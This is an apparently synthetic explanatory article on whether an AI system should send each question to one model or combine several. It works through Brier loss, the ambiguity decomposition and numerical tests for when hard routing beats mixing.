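# Routing each question to one agent or mixing several: when the best agent should get all the weight

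## Routing to one agent and mixing several: what is being decided

Many AI systems can draw on more than one model. They can send each question to the single model that looks best for it, or put the question to several models and combine their answers. Models differ in what they are good at, so a system that picks the right one gets the full benefit of that model's expertise. But models also make different mistakes, and combining their answers lets some of those mistakes cancel.

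The choice comes up most visibly in routers, services that stand between users and a pool of language models. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a product announcement from November 2026, describes a router that estimates how well each of more than 40 models would answer a request, then picks one. The choice also comes up when models discuss a question with each other. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. A simple model of opinion change fitted the discussions well, and in that model the group's final view is a weighted average of the agents' initial views. The weights varied from question to question and tended to be concentrated on a few agents, although nobody had trained a router. An older version of the choice occurs within single neural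 networks that have mixture-of-experts layers, an idea that goes back to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. In such a layer, a gating network uses the input to set how much each of several expert subnetworks contributes.

### Three agents and one question

An agent here is any model or copy of a model that gives its own answer, so two copies of the same model with different instructions count as two agents. Suppose a system asks three agents which planet has the shortest day out of Jupiter, Saturn and Mercury. The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. Saturn takes a little over half an hour longer, so an agent could easily choose it by mistake.

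Each agent has a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, obtain beliefs from language models by reading off the raw scores that a model gives the options at the point where it commits to an answer, and rescaling those scores to sum to one. If a model's output contains no usable answer, they assign equal probabilities to all the options. For the planet question, let the beliefs be these (the last column comes up shortly):

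| | Jupiter (correct) | Saturn | Mercury | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Agent 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

The system gives each agent a weight, which sets how much that agent counts on this question. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. A rule called the router sets them using the question, the agents' answers, or both. In hard routing, one agent gets all the weight, so weights of 1, 0 and 0 make the system's belief identical to agent 1's. In soft mixing, at least two agents get some weight. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 produce a belief of 0.62 in Jupiter, 0.28 in Saturn and 0.10 in Mercury.

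A fixed ensemble is a mixture whose weights never change. It might give each of three agents a third of the weight whether the question concerns planets or contract law. How widely a system spreads its weight is separate from whether the weights depend on the question. A soft mixture can adapt by favoring agent 1 for astronomy and agent 2 for law while still giving all three some weight. A system that always uses agent 1 puts all its weight on one agent but doesn't adapt. Always using the best single agent is a useful baseline, because a router that cannot outperform it is only worth using if it saves money.

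### Brier loss and local risk

To compare these arrangements one needs a measure of how bad a belief is. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for weather forecasts. Write the outcome as probability one on what happened and zero on everything else, then add up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. For agent 1 the sum is

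(0.8 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

The loss ranges from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one. (For yes-or-no questions, many people now use a version that ranges from 0 to 1.) Agent 2 has a loss of 0.62 and agent 3 has a loss of 0.86.

Counting right and wrong answers is simpler, but it treats an agent that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure. Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their forecasts. The squared distance has that property because an agent does best on average by stating the probabilities it has good reason to hold.

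Routing depends on each agent's local risk, which is its expected loss on a given question or kind of question. The loss from a single answer isn't enough to judge an agent. Suppose agent 1 answers many astronomy questions by putting 0.8 on one option and 0.1 on each of the other two, and its favoured option is right seven times in ten. Its loss is 0.06 when it is right and 0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.46 when it is wrong. Its local risk on these questions is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 1.46 = 0.48, eight times its loss on the planet question. The agent is slightly overconfident. If it had put 0.7 on its favoured option and 0.15 on each of the others, its risk would have been 0.465.

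An agent with low local risk is locally competent. "Local" can refer to a kind of question as broad as astronomy or to something much narrower. Bause and colleagues define risk given the beliefs that all the agents hold, so each combination of beliefs has its own risk. When agent 1 favours one option while agents 2 and 3 lean towards another, for example, agent 1's risk may be much higher than its risk on astronomy in general. An agent's overall risk averages over all such cases, so the best agent overall need not be the best for a given question.

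### What a locally better agent has to make up for

The last row of the table illustrates the case for mixing. The three agents' losses average 0.51, but the average of their beliefs has a loss of only 0.42. Under Brier loss, an averaged belief always has a lower loss than the agents in it have on average, unless they all hold the same belief. The improvement, here 0.09, equals the diversity of the beliefs, which is the weighted average of their squared distances from their weighted mean. Hard routing gets no such improvement because it uses only one belief, so the diversity is zero.

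That hardly matters on the planet question. A system that picked agent 1 would have a loss of 0.06, far below the loss of the average, while picking agent 3 would incur about twice the loss of the average.

A mixture can also beat the best possible choice of a single agent. For example, when the correct answer is Jupiter, one agent might split its belief evenly between Jupiter and Saturn, and another evenly between Jupiter and Mercury. Each has a loss of 0.5. Their average puts 0.5 on Jupiter and 0.25 on each of the others, for a loss of 0.375. The average has a lower loss because the agents put their remaining belief on different wrong answers.

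Hard routing is therefore worthwhile only when the chosen agent is better than the alternatives by enough to make up for the lost diversity. Bause and colleagues state this condition for a comparison with a fixed ensemble. The best possible mixture for the particular question is harder to beat.

### Four ways to combine agents

All of this assumes that combining agents means averaging their beliefs, but systems combine agents in at least four ways, and the case for mixing differs in each.

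Averaging beliefs keeps the most information, and it is the only one of the four to which the arithmetic above applies directly. It requires the agents' probabilities, which are easy to get for a short list of options but harder to get for free text. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that average the models' probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). Models often have different vocabularies, so these methods first have to map them onto a common one. Xiong and colleagues use a related method, log-linear pooling, which adds the logarithms of the probabilities and is therefore equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. On the planet question, the products are 0.096 for Jupiter, 0.030 for Saturn and 0.001 for Mercury, or 76%, 24% and 1% after rescaling. Multiplying penalizes any option that even one agent considers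 unlikely, so agent 1's low probability for Saturn reduces Saturn's share. The exact link between diversity and Brier loss holds for the plain average but not for the product.

Voting discards the probabilities and counts each agent's favourite. Here Saturn wins by two votes to one, although both the average and the product favour Jupiter, because agent 2's narrow preference for Saturn counts as much as agent 1's strong preference for Jupiter. The traditional argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which predicts that a majority becomes more reliable as one adds independent, competent advisers (Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*). If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only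 70% of the time. Fujie adds that disagreement becomes nearly inevitable as even an ideal panel grows, so a split vote does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong. With the three independent advisers above, 63% of votes are split.

A system can also pick one finished answer and discard the rest. The agents' errors then don't cancel, so the benefit depends entirely on how well the system picks, and if every agent is wrong, its pick is wrong too. Some ways of picking are similar to voting. For essays or computer code, where there are no fixed options to count votes for, several methods in Chen and colleagues' survey return whichever response most resembles the others.

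The remaining way is to write a new answer from several. OpenRouter, a company that offers many models through one interface, sells a service called Fusion that does this. A panel of models answers in parallel, a judge model lists where the responses agree, where they contradict each other and what they miss, and another model uses that analysis to write the final answer. The new answer can join a correct first half from one agent to a correct second half from another, which neither voting nor picking can do. It can also lose a correct answer that one of the agents gave. Because the result is not an average, only experiments can show whether this method helps.

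The choice of rule affects measured accuracy. Xiong and colleagues applied several rules to the same answers from five models on multiple-choice questions, and reported separate results for disputed questions, where no more than three of the five models agreed. On those questions, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, taking the most confident model's answer was right 48.5% of the time, majority voting 49.4% and log-linear pooling 54.9%. With models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the figures were 48.2%, 51.1% and 53.1%. Pooling was the most accurate in both cases, but it beat voting by 5.5 percentage points with the smaller models and only 2.0 with the larger ones. Confidence is only one way to pick a model, and a better way could change the order.

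### Routing before and after the agents answer

A router can act before or after the agents answer. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) make this one of the main distinctions in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. A router that acts before any agent has answered can use only the question and what it knows about the agents' past performance. If it acts afterwards, it can also use the answers and the agents' confidence in them.

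Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, show in detail how the first kind works. Their router, PISA, turns the question into a vector of numbers and measures how close it lies to each of several clusters of earlier questions. From those distances a separate predictor for each model estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. PISA then picks the model with the highest value of

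α × (estimated probability of a correct answer) + (1 − α) × (1 − cost),

where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the user sets α, the importance of quality. Take an expensive model with an estimated 80% chance of success and a cost of 1, and a cheap one with 70% and a cost of 0.2. At α = 1 the expensive model wins. At α = 0.9 the two are nearly level, at 0.72 and 0.71, and at any lower setting that a cost-conscious user might choose the cheap one wins comfortably.

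In the planet example, a router of this kind would choose agent 1 because the question was about astronomy and agent 1 had a good record there. It could not take into account that agents 2 and 3 leaned towards Saturn, because neither would have run. Running only one agent saves money, sometimes enough to justify a real loss of quality. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports on a router from the internet company Cloudflare that picks one model per request. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as sending every request to Claude Opus 5.5, and its success rate was ten points lower.

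Hard routing after all three agents have answered saves no computation, so the only reason to do it is that the chosen agent is more accurate alone than when mixed with the other two. This makes it a cleaner test of local competence against diversity than routing before the agents answer. Routing beforehand can be sensible even when it is less accurate than mixing, because only the chosen agent has to run.

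Some systems fall between routing and mixing. Moslem and Kelleher describe a cascade as trying a small model first and calling a larger one only if the first answer looks inadequate, so its cost depends on how many models it runs. PISA-E, Urso and colleagues' extension of PISA, selects from one to eleven models based on the question and runs them in parallel. It then returns a single response, favouring one that resembles the others and comes from a model with a high estimated chance of success. Such a system can use several models but still return only one model's response, and it bears the cost of running every model it selected.

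## Calculate what hard routing gains and what diversity it gives up

On the planet question, averaging the three beliefs reduced the loss by exactly their diversity. The same holds for any beliefs and any weights. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the disagreement among an ensemble's members its ambiguity, so the result is called the ambiguity decomposition. We can use it to calculate both what a router gains by choosing a good agent and what it gives up by ignoring the rest.

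### The ambiguity decomposition

Write sⱼ for agent j's belief, aⱼ for its weight, and y for the correct answer, written as a one and zeros as in the Brier loss. The mixture's belief is the weighted mean, m = Σ aⱼsⱼ. An agent's error is its difference from the mixture plus the mixture's own error:

sⱼ − y = (sⱼ − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides gives

‖sⱼ − y‖² = ‖sⱼ − m‖² + 2(sⱼ − m)·(m − y) + ‖m − y‖²,

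where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Now take the weighted average over the agents. The middle term disappears, because differences from a weighted mean average out to zero. The term ‖m − y‖² is the same for every agent, so averaging leaves it alone. Rearranging what remains gives

‖m − y‖² = Σ aⱼ‖sⱼ − y‖² − Σ aⱼ‖sⱼ − m‖²,

or in words,

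loss of the mixture = average loss of the agents − diversity.

The derivation requires the weights to sum to one, but the agents need not be independent, competent or well calibrated. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the result for neural networks that output a single number. They remarked that it is easy to extend to several outputs, and a list of probabilities counts as several outputs.

Krogh and Vedelsby point out that diversity can be estimated from unlabeled data, meaning questions whose correct answers haven't been supplied, because it doesn't depend on those answers. A router's designer can therefore estimate how much diversity hard routing would give up using only unlabeled questions, but needs labeled ones to estimate what it would gain.

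The agents' average loss must be at least as large as their diversity, because the mixture's loss cannot fall below zero. So wherever agents disagree strongly, some of them are badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training examples. At each step they picked, from 800 random inputs, the one on which their networks disagreed most, and added it to the training set with its correct output. The networks learned a simple test function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

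Other losses have similar identities, but some are less convenient. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a system averages probabilities, the diversity term for log loss depends on which answer is right, so unmarked questions are no longer enough to calculate it. The dependence goes away if the system multiplies the beliefs instead, as in log-linear pooling. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) uses that version for classification, with a different measure of distance between beliefs in place of squared distance.

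### When a router beats a fixed ensemble

A router has to set its weights before it knows the answer, so what matters is risk. Bause and colleagues write S for the beliefs of all the agents, and let the weights as well as the local risks depend on S. Once S is known, the weights and the diversity are fixed numbers, so only the agents' losses turn into expectations:

risk of the mixture given S = Σ aⱼ(S)rⱼ(S) − D(S).

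Here rⱼ(S) is agent j's local risk and D(S) is the diversity under the weights aⱼ(S). The algebra is the same if the router also uses the question, provided that the local risks also depend on it.

Now compare the router with a fixed ensemble whose weights are fⱼ. Averaging over all questions, their risks are

router: average of Σ aⱼrⱼ − average of Dₐ
fixed ensemble: average of Σ fⱼrⱼ − average of D_f

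where Dₐ and D_f are the diversities under the two sets of weights. The router has the lower risk exactly when

average of Σ (fⱼ − aⱼ)rⱼ > average of (D_f − Dₐ).

On the left is the reduction in average risk from moving weight towards locally competent agents. On the right is the diversity lost by moving it. Under hard routing Dₐ is zero, so the router loses all of the ensemble's diversity, and the condition becomes

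average of (Σ fⱼrⱼ − risk of the chosen agent) > average of D_f.

Both sides are averages over questions, so a router can satisfy the condition and still do worse than the ensemble on many individual questions.

### A worked example

Suppose three agents answer astronomy questions with two options each. Call the option that agent 1 favours A. The agents' beliefs in A are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and A is right on 80% of these questions. An agent that puts probability p on A has a loss of 2(1 − p)² if A is right and 2p² if it is wrong, since it misses by the same amount on both options. Agent 1's risk is therefore

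0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.62 = 0.34.

The same calculation gives a risk of 0.40 for agent 2 and 0.82 for agent 3, so the average risk of the three agents is 0.52. Their average belief in A is 0.6. Agents 1 and 3 each have a squared distance of 0.18 from it and agent 2's is 0, so the diversity is 0.36/3 = 0.12. The equal mixture has a risk of 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40.

Hard routing to agent 1 gains 0.52 − 0.34 = 0.18 and gives up 0.12 in diversity, for a net gain of 0.06. Routing to agent 2 would gain 0.12 and give up 0.12, for a net gain of zero, which is always the result when agent 2's belief is the same as the mixture's.

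Agent 1's win depends heavily on how often A is right. If A were right 75% of the time, agent 1 and the equal mixture would have the same risk, because 0.75 is halfway between their beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6. Below 75%, the mixture would win. The diversity would stay at 0.12 because the beliefs don't change. A fairly small error in estimating agent 1's competence can therefore reverse the decision.

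This result also depends on the equal mixture including agent 3, which raises the ensemble's risk enough to make hard routing look good. An equal mixture of only agents 1 and 2 has an average risk of 0.37 and a diversity of 0.045, so its risk is 0.325, lower than agent 1's 0.34. The condition compares hard routing with only one ensemble, so passing it doesn't show that agent 1 should get all the weight. Agent 1 should get all the weight only if no mixture has a lower risk, and the mixture of agents 1 and 2 has a lower risk.

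Krogh and Vedelsby derived a condition for the best fixed weights, which is that a member's own error minus its squared distance from the ensemble is the same for every member with nonzero weight. In the equal mixture of three, this difference is 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16 for agent 1, 0.40 for agent 2 and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 for agent 3, so agent 1, with the lowest, should have more weight. With two thirds of the weight on agent 1 and one third on agent 2, the mixture's belief is 0.8 and the differences all equal 0.32, which is also the mixture's risk. Krogh and Vedelsby add that a member's best weight can be zero if the member is inaccurate enough or too closely correlated with the others.

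Hard routing gains nothing when the agents have equal risk. Suppose two agents put 0.9 and 0.5 on A, and A is right 70% of the time. Both have a risk of 0.50. Their average belief is 0.7, their diversity is 0.08, and the mixture's risk is 0.42, so choosing either agent alone gives up 0.08. The mixture does well because the two agents miss the true frequency by the same amount in opposite directions. In general, for two equally weighted agents, hard routing to the better one beats the mixture only if its risk is lower than the other's by more than twice the diversity, which is 0.16 here.

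### When a router beats the best single agent

The other baseline is the best single agent, used for everything. Suppose the three agents in the worked example also answer law questions, again with beliefs in A of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but A is right on only 60% of those. Agent 1 is now badly overconfident. The risks are as follows, with astronomy and law equally common in the last column:

| | Astronomy | Law | Overall |
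|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Agent 3 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Equal mixture | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Best agent for each subject | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Agent 2 is the best single agent, with an overall risk of 0.44. A router that always chose the locally best agent would have a risk of 0.41. Bause and colleagues call this 0.03 difference the specialization gain. It is large when different agents are best on different questions, and zero when one agent is best everywhere.

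A real router also puts some weight on agents that are not the locally best, and its routing regret is the extra average risk that this causes. The router's risk is therefore the risk of perfect choice, plus the regret, minus whatever diversity it retains. The best single agent's risk is the risk of perfect choice plus the specialization gain. Comparing the two, the router wins exactly when

specialization gain + retained diversity > routing regret.

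A hard router keeps no diversity, so in this example its regret must stay below 0.03. A router that sent every question to agent 1 would have no regret on astronomy and 0.66 − 0.48 = 0.18 on law. Its average regret would be 0.09, and it would do worse than agent 2. To avoid this, the router has to look at the subject of each question, because the agents' beliefs are the same in both subjects and it can't infer the subject from them.

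Soft mixing can achieve lower risk than hard routing because it keeps some diversity. Suppose a router gives agents 1 and 2 weights of two thirds and one third on astronomy, and uses agent 2 alone on law. Its average regret is 0.01, because agent 2 is slightly worse at astronomy, but mixing the two agents keeps an average diversity of 0.02. The router's risk is 0.44 − 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.40, slightly lower than that of a perfect hard router.

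A fixed ensemble cannot use local differences in competence. According to Bause and colleagues, it beats the best single agent only if its diversity exceeds the gap between the agents' average risk and the best agent's risk. In the table, the gap is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 and the diversity is also 0.12, so the equal mixture ties with agent 2.

With real models, the gap between the best model and the others can be small enough for mixing to win. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts from five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025. They used a logarithmic score that gives 0 points to a forecast of 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. The models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so giving weight to a model other than the best lowered the average individual score only slightly. Mixing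 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were similar. Moving weight towards a model that the team had fine-tuned for forecasting gained about 2.7 points. The best mixture of these three gave the fine-tuned model 56% of the weight, Gemini 26% and GPT-5 18%.

Aitchison and colleagues then searched for the best team of five forecasts, allowing at most three from each model. The winning team had two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but leaving it out worsened the team's score by about 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other member. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini worsened the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could largely replace the other. The search isn't a fair test of using one model alone, because no team could take all five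 forecasts from the same model. The three-model mixtures are better evidence because they could put all the weight on one model. But the researchers chose the weights and scored the mixtures on the same 113 questions, which probably overstates the gain.

### When expertise does not overlap

Hard routing looks best when each agent has a different area of expertise. Bause and colleagues analyse an idealized case in which every question falls within exactly one agent's expertise. That agent puts a high probability on the correct answer, and the others spread their probability evenly over the options. With three agents whose areas of expertise are equally large, four options per question, and an expert that puts 0.9 on the correct answer, hard routing to the expert has a risk of 0.013. The equal mixture, which is the best fixed ensemble in this case, has a risk of 0.379, and using any single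 agent for every question has a risk of 0.504. Compared with a single agent, routing gains 0.491 and gives up a diversity of only 0.125.

The mixture's most probable answer is still always correct, because the mixture puts 0.467 on the right option and 0.178 on each of the others. If users see only the answer, not its probability, hard routing is no more accurate than averaging here.

That changes if the agents favour the same wrong answer outside their own expertise, a case Bause and colleagues also consider. Suppose the two non-experts each put 0.7 on one wrong option and 0.1 on each of the other three, including the right one. The equal mixture then puts 0.48 on the wrong option and 0.37 on the right one, so it answers incorrectly every time, with a risk of 0.64. Hard routing to the expert still has a risk of 0.013. The diversity is 0.243, almost twice what it was when the non-experts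 were merely ignorant, yet the mixture is much worse, so looking only at diversity would mislead a designer. Both cases assume that the router always finds the expert, which is the hard part in practice.

### Two training losses that differ by the diversity

So far the agents have been given. When a system trains its agents and its router together, the choice of loss affects whether specialists emerge at all. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, compared two losses for a set of expert networks and a gating network, which plays the part of the router. With oⱼ for expert j's output, pⱼ for its weight and d for the desired output, they are

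blended loss: ‖d − Σ pⱼoⱼ‖²
separate loss: Σ pⱼ‖d − oⱼ‖².

The blended loss scores the combined output. The separate loss scores each expert on its own and averages the scores with weights pⱼ, which gives the expected loss if the gate picks one expert at random with those probabilities. By the ambiguity decomposition, the blended loss equals the separate loss minus the diversity, so training on the separate loss does not reward disagreement among the experts.

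Suppose the desired output is 10, and two equally weighted experts output 10 and 6. The blend is 8, so the blended loss is (10 − 8)² = 4. The separate loss is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, and the difference of 4 is the diversity. Training on the blended loss raises both outputs because the blend is too low, which pushes the first expert above 10 even though it was already right. Training on the separate loss changes only the second expert. Hinton uses a similar picture in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts* to explain that always averaging is bad for training because each model ends up compensating for the combined error of the others.

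Under the separate loss, training the gate raises the weight of any expert whose error on a case is below the weighted average and lowers the weight of the rest. An expert with more weight on a case also learns more from it, so small initial differences grow and each expert specializes in the cases where it started ahead. With the experts fixed, the separate loss is lowest when all the weight is on the expert with the smallest error, since any weight elsewhere raises the average. The blended loss can be lowest at a mixture. In the astronomy example, a gate trained on the separate loss would put all the weight on agent 1, with a risk of 0.34, even though the mixture has a risk of 0.32.

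In their experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss, a logarithmic variant of the separate loss. Early in training, when the weights are equal, the separate loss makes the expert that fits a case best learn from it most slowly, because that expert has the smallest error. The logarithmic variant makes that expert learn fastest. The team trained mixtures of four or eight very simple experts to tell four vowels apart, using recordings of 75 speakers. In every run, all but two or three of the experts ended up with practically no weight on any case. The mixtures were right on 90% of the test cases, the same as ordinary single networks, but took about half as many passes through the training data.

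Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, trained a mixture of experts to recognize ten vowels. After training, the gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1, which is effectively hard routing. On speakers who were not in the training data, the mixture made errors on 15.1% of cases and a single network on 23.3%, when both received only the two main resonant frequencies of each vowel. The comparison supports specialization, but it doesn't show that giving up diversity was worthwhile, because the alternative was a single network and not an ensemble.

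### Does training for diversity help?

Since the blended loss measures what a mixture will actually be judged on, it seems the natural one to train a mixture with. Jeffares and colleagues found otherwise. They trained ensembles on

average loss of the members − β × diversity,

where β = 0 trains each member separately and β = 1 trains them on the loss of the blend. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, separate training won for all eight network designs they tried. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks was right 68.1% of the time with separate training and 62.7% with blended training. For five SqueezeNets the figures were 56.3% and 42.7%.

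Their explanation is that blended training rewards disagreement that doesn't improve predictions. If two members both output 10 and the target is 10, one can drift to 110 and the other to −90 without changing the blend. This increases diversity greatly without the members learning anything. To check for this, Jeffares and colleagues removed each member's constant bias in a way that left the ensemble's predictions unchanged. On four datasets, this generally eliminated about half of the diversity at β = 1. Dropping a few members at random also did far more damage to ensembles trained this way, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled. Most of these problems appeared only as β got close to 1.

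These results are consistent with the decomposition, which holds for whatever beliefs the agents end up with. Diversity lowers the mixture's loss if the average loss stays the same, but training for diversity can also raise the average loss. The ensembles in these experiments had no router, so we can't tell from them whether a router should take diversity into account.

Veselý and Jitaru tested that separately. They never let the experts learn from the diversity term, and compared routers that learned from it with routers that didn't, using 100 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups on each of four tasks. Letting the router learn from diversity improved performance by about 5% on average on three tasks, but not on the fourth, recognizing house numbers in photographs. But the experts became more diverse on only two of the tasks, and most of the benefit seems to have come from more accurate experts.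 The networks were deliberately small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models.

In the same experiments, a learned soft router did better than a fixed ensemble with equal weights on all four tasks, by about 20% on the house numbers. Veselý and Jitaru also tried two ways of combining the proposals of several routers. One of them, a geometric mean, concentrated the weight on very few experts for each input, and on the regression tasks it came close to picking a single expert. It did worse than a plain average of the proposals on three of the four tasks, by 12% on predicting bicycle rentals and about 2% on two others. They suggest that it made too little use of experts that complement each other, in which case the lost diversity outweighed the gain from selection.

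## Test whether the best agent alone beats every mixture

In the astronomy example, agent 1 beat one mixture but lost to another, and infinitely many more could be compared with it. But under Brier loss, a designer needs only one comparison for each of the other agents.

### The condition under Brier loss

Suppose agent k is the candidate for all the weight. Take any mixture, with belief m, and split its error into agent k's error and the difference between the two beliefs:

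m − y = (sₖ − y) + (m − sₖ).

Squaring gives

‖m − y‖² = ‖sₖ − y‖² + 2(sₖ − y)·(m − sₖ) + ‖m − sₖ‖².

The difference m − sₖ is the weighted average of the differences sⱼ − sₖ, and for each agent j

2(sₖ − y)·(sⱼ − sₖ) = ‖sⱼ − y‖² − ‖sₖ − y‖² − ‖sⱼ − sₖ‖².

Now take expectations, and write dⱼₖ for the expected squared distance between the beliefs of agents j and k. The result is

risk of the mixture = rₖ + Σ aⱼ(rⱼ − rₖ − dⱼₖ) + expected ‖m − sₖ‖².

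So agent k should get all the weight if and only if, for every other agent j,

rⱼ − rₖ ≥ dⱼₖ.

If the condition holds, every term after rₖ is zero or positive, so no mixture has a lower risk than agent k. If it fails for some agent j, giving agent j a small weight ε and agent k the rest changes the risk by ε(rⱼ − rₖ − dⱼₖ) + ε²dⱼₖ, which is negative when ε is small enough. The risk is lowest at ε = ½(1 − (rⱼ − rₖ)/dⱼₖ), so the best mixture of two agents never gives the worse one more than half the weight.

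It is enough to test mixtures of agent k with one other agent at a time, because the risk is convex in the weights. This means that if no small shift of weight away from agent k lowers the risk, no large shift does either. For example, if mixing agent 1 with only agent 2 or only agent 3 doesn't improve on agent 1 alone, mixing all three won't either.

Two equally good agents have a risk gap of zero, so the condition holds only if their beliefs are always the same. If their beliefs ever differ, equal weights are best and lower the risk by a quarter of dⱼₖ. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends this to larger groups. If all the agents are equally good, the best fixed weights are those that maximize diversity, and if every pair is also equally far apart, those weights are equal.

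Krüger works with a family of scores that includes Brier loss and some common scores for forecasts of quantities, such as next year's inflation. The ambiguity decomposition and the test both hold for every score in the family, with the score's own distance replacing the squared distance.

### With two options, the truth must lie beyond the best agent

In the astronomy example, the three agents put 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on option A, and A is right 80% of the time. Agent 2's risk is 0.06 higher than agent 1's, which is less than the squared distance between their beliefs (0.18), so the test fails. This result is correct because the best mixture of the two has a risk of 0.32, which is lower than agent 1's.

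Excluding agent 3 isn't justified either, even though its risk is more than twice agent 1's, because the risk gap of 0.48 is smaller than the squared distance of 0.72. A mixture with five sixths of the weight on agent 1 and one sixth on agent 3 also has a risk of 0.32. Both mixtures put a probability of 0.8 on A, which is how often A is right, so no belief could have a lower risk.

Now suppose A is right 95% of the time and the beliefs are unchanged. The agents' risks become 0.10, 0.34 and 0.94. The gaps of 0.24 and 0.84 exceed the squared distances of 0.18 and 0.72, so agent 1 should get all the weight.

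A short formula explains the change. If A is right with probability t, an agent that puts p on A has a risk of

2t(1 − t) + 2(p − t)².

Only the second part depends on the agent, and it grows with the distance between p and t. Averages of these three beliefs can take any value from 0.3 to 0.9, so some mixture matches t exactly when t is in that range. If t is 0.9 or more, no average gets closer than agent 1. The most extreme agent should therefore get all the weight only if it is not overconfident. An agent in the middle should get it only if its belief happens to equal t. Agent 2 passed the test on the law questions because A was right on exactly 60% of them, and each gap there equalled the corresponding distance.

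Hard routing can be best in more cases when a question has more options. Suppose that the true chances are 0.7 for Jupiter, 0.1 for Saturn and 0.2 for Mercury. One agent's belief is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another's is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The risk gap of 0.045 exceeds the squared distance of 0.035, so the first agent should get all the weight, even though it is overconfident about Jupiter. Mixing in the second agent would reduce that overconfidence, but it would also raise Saturn's probability, which is already correct, and lower Mercury's, which is already too low.

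Krüger discusses a rule, due to Taylor, that gives all the weight to the most central forecast. Krüger says the rule makes sense if one believes beforehand that the central forecast is better than each of the others by a large enough margin. Under Brier loss, that margin is the squared distance between the two forecasts. When three forecasts of a yes-or-no event all differ, the middle one can reach the margin only by being exactly right. With many options, a central forecast is usually not a mixture of the others, so the rule has a better chance of meeting the condition.

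The test result also depends on how finely the designer groups the questions. Suppose that agent 1 puts 0.9 on A for every question in a batch, and that A is always right on the first half of the questions and right 85% of the time on the second half. A is right 92.5% of the time overall, so agent 1 passes the test for the batch, but it fails on the second half. Passing means that no single set of weights for the whole batch can do better. A router that can tell the two halves apart may still gain by mixing on the second.

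### The test as a correlation

Agents whose errors are highly correlated have little to offer each other, and the test can take that form. Let cⱼₖ be the expected product of the two agents' errors, (sⱼ − y)·(sₖ − y). Then dⱼₖ = rⱼ + rₖ − 2cⱼₖ, and substituting this into the condition leaves

cⱼₖ ≥ rₖ.

Dividing by the two agents' root-mean-square errors, √rⱼ and √rₖ, gives

correlation of the errors ≥ √rₖ / √rⱼ.

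For the better agent alone to beat every mixture of the two, the correlation of their errors must be at least the ratio of the better agent's root-mean-square error to the worse one's. This correlation is computed from the raw errors, whereas the usual coefficient first subtracts each agent's average error. The two are equal when the average errors are zero.

| A is right | Agent 1 against | Risk gap | Squared distance | Correlation | Needed |
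|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Agent 2 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 80% | Agent 3 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 95% | Agent 2 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 95% | Agent 3 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Agent 1 passes in the 95% case, even though its correlation with agent 2 is slightly lower, because its much larger lead reduces the correlation required. When agents are close in quality, the required correlation is high. If their risks are 0.09 and 0.10, the better agent should work alone only if their errors have a correlation of at least 0.95. Even an agent with twice the risk of the best one should get some weight unless the correlation is at least 0.71.

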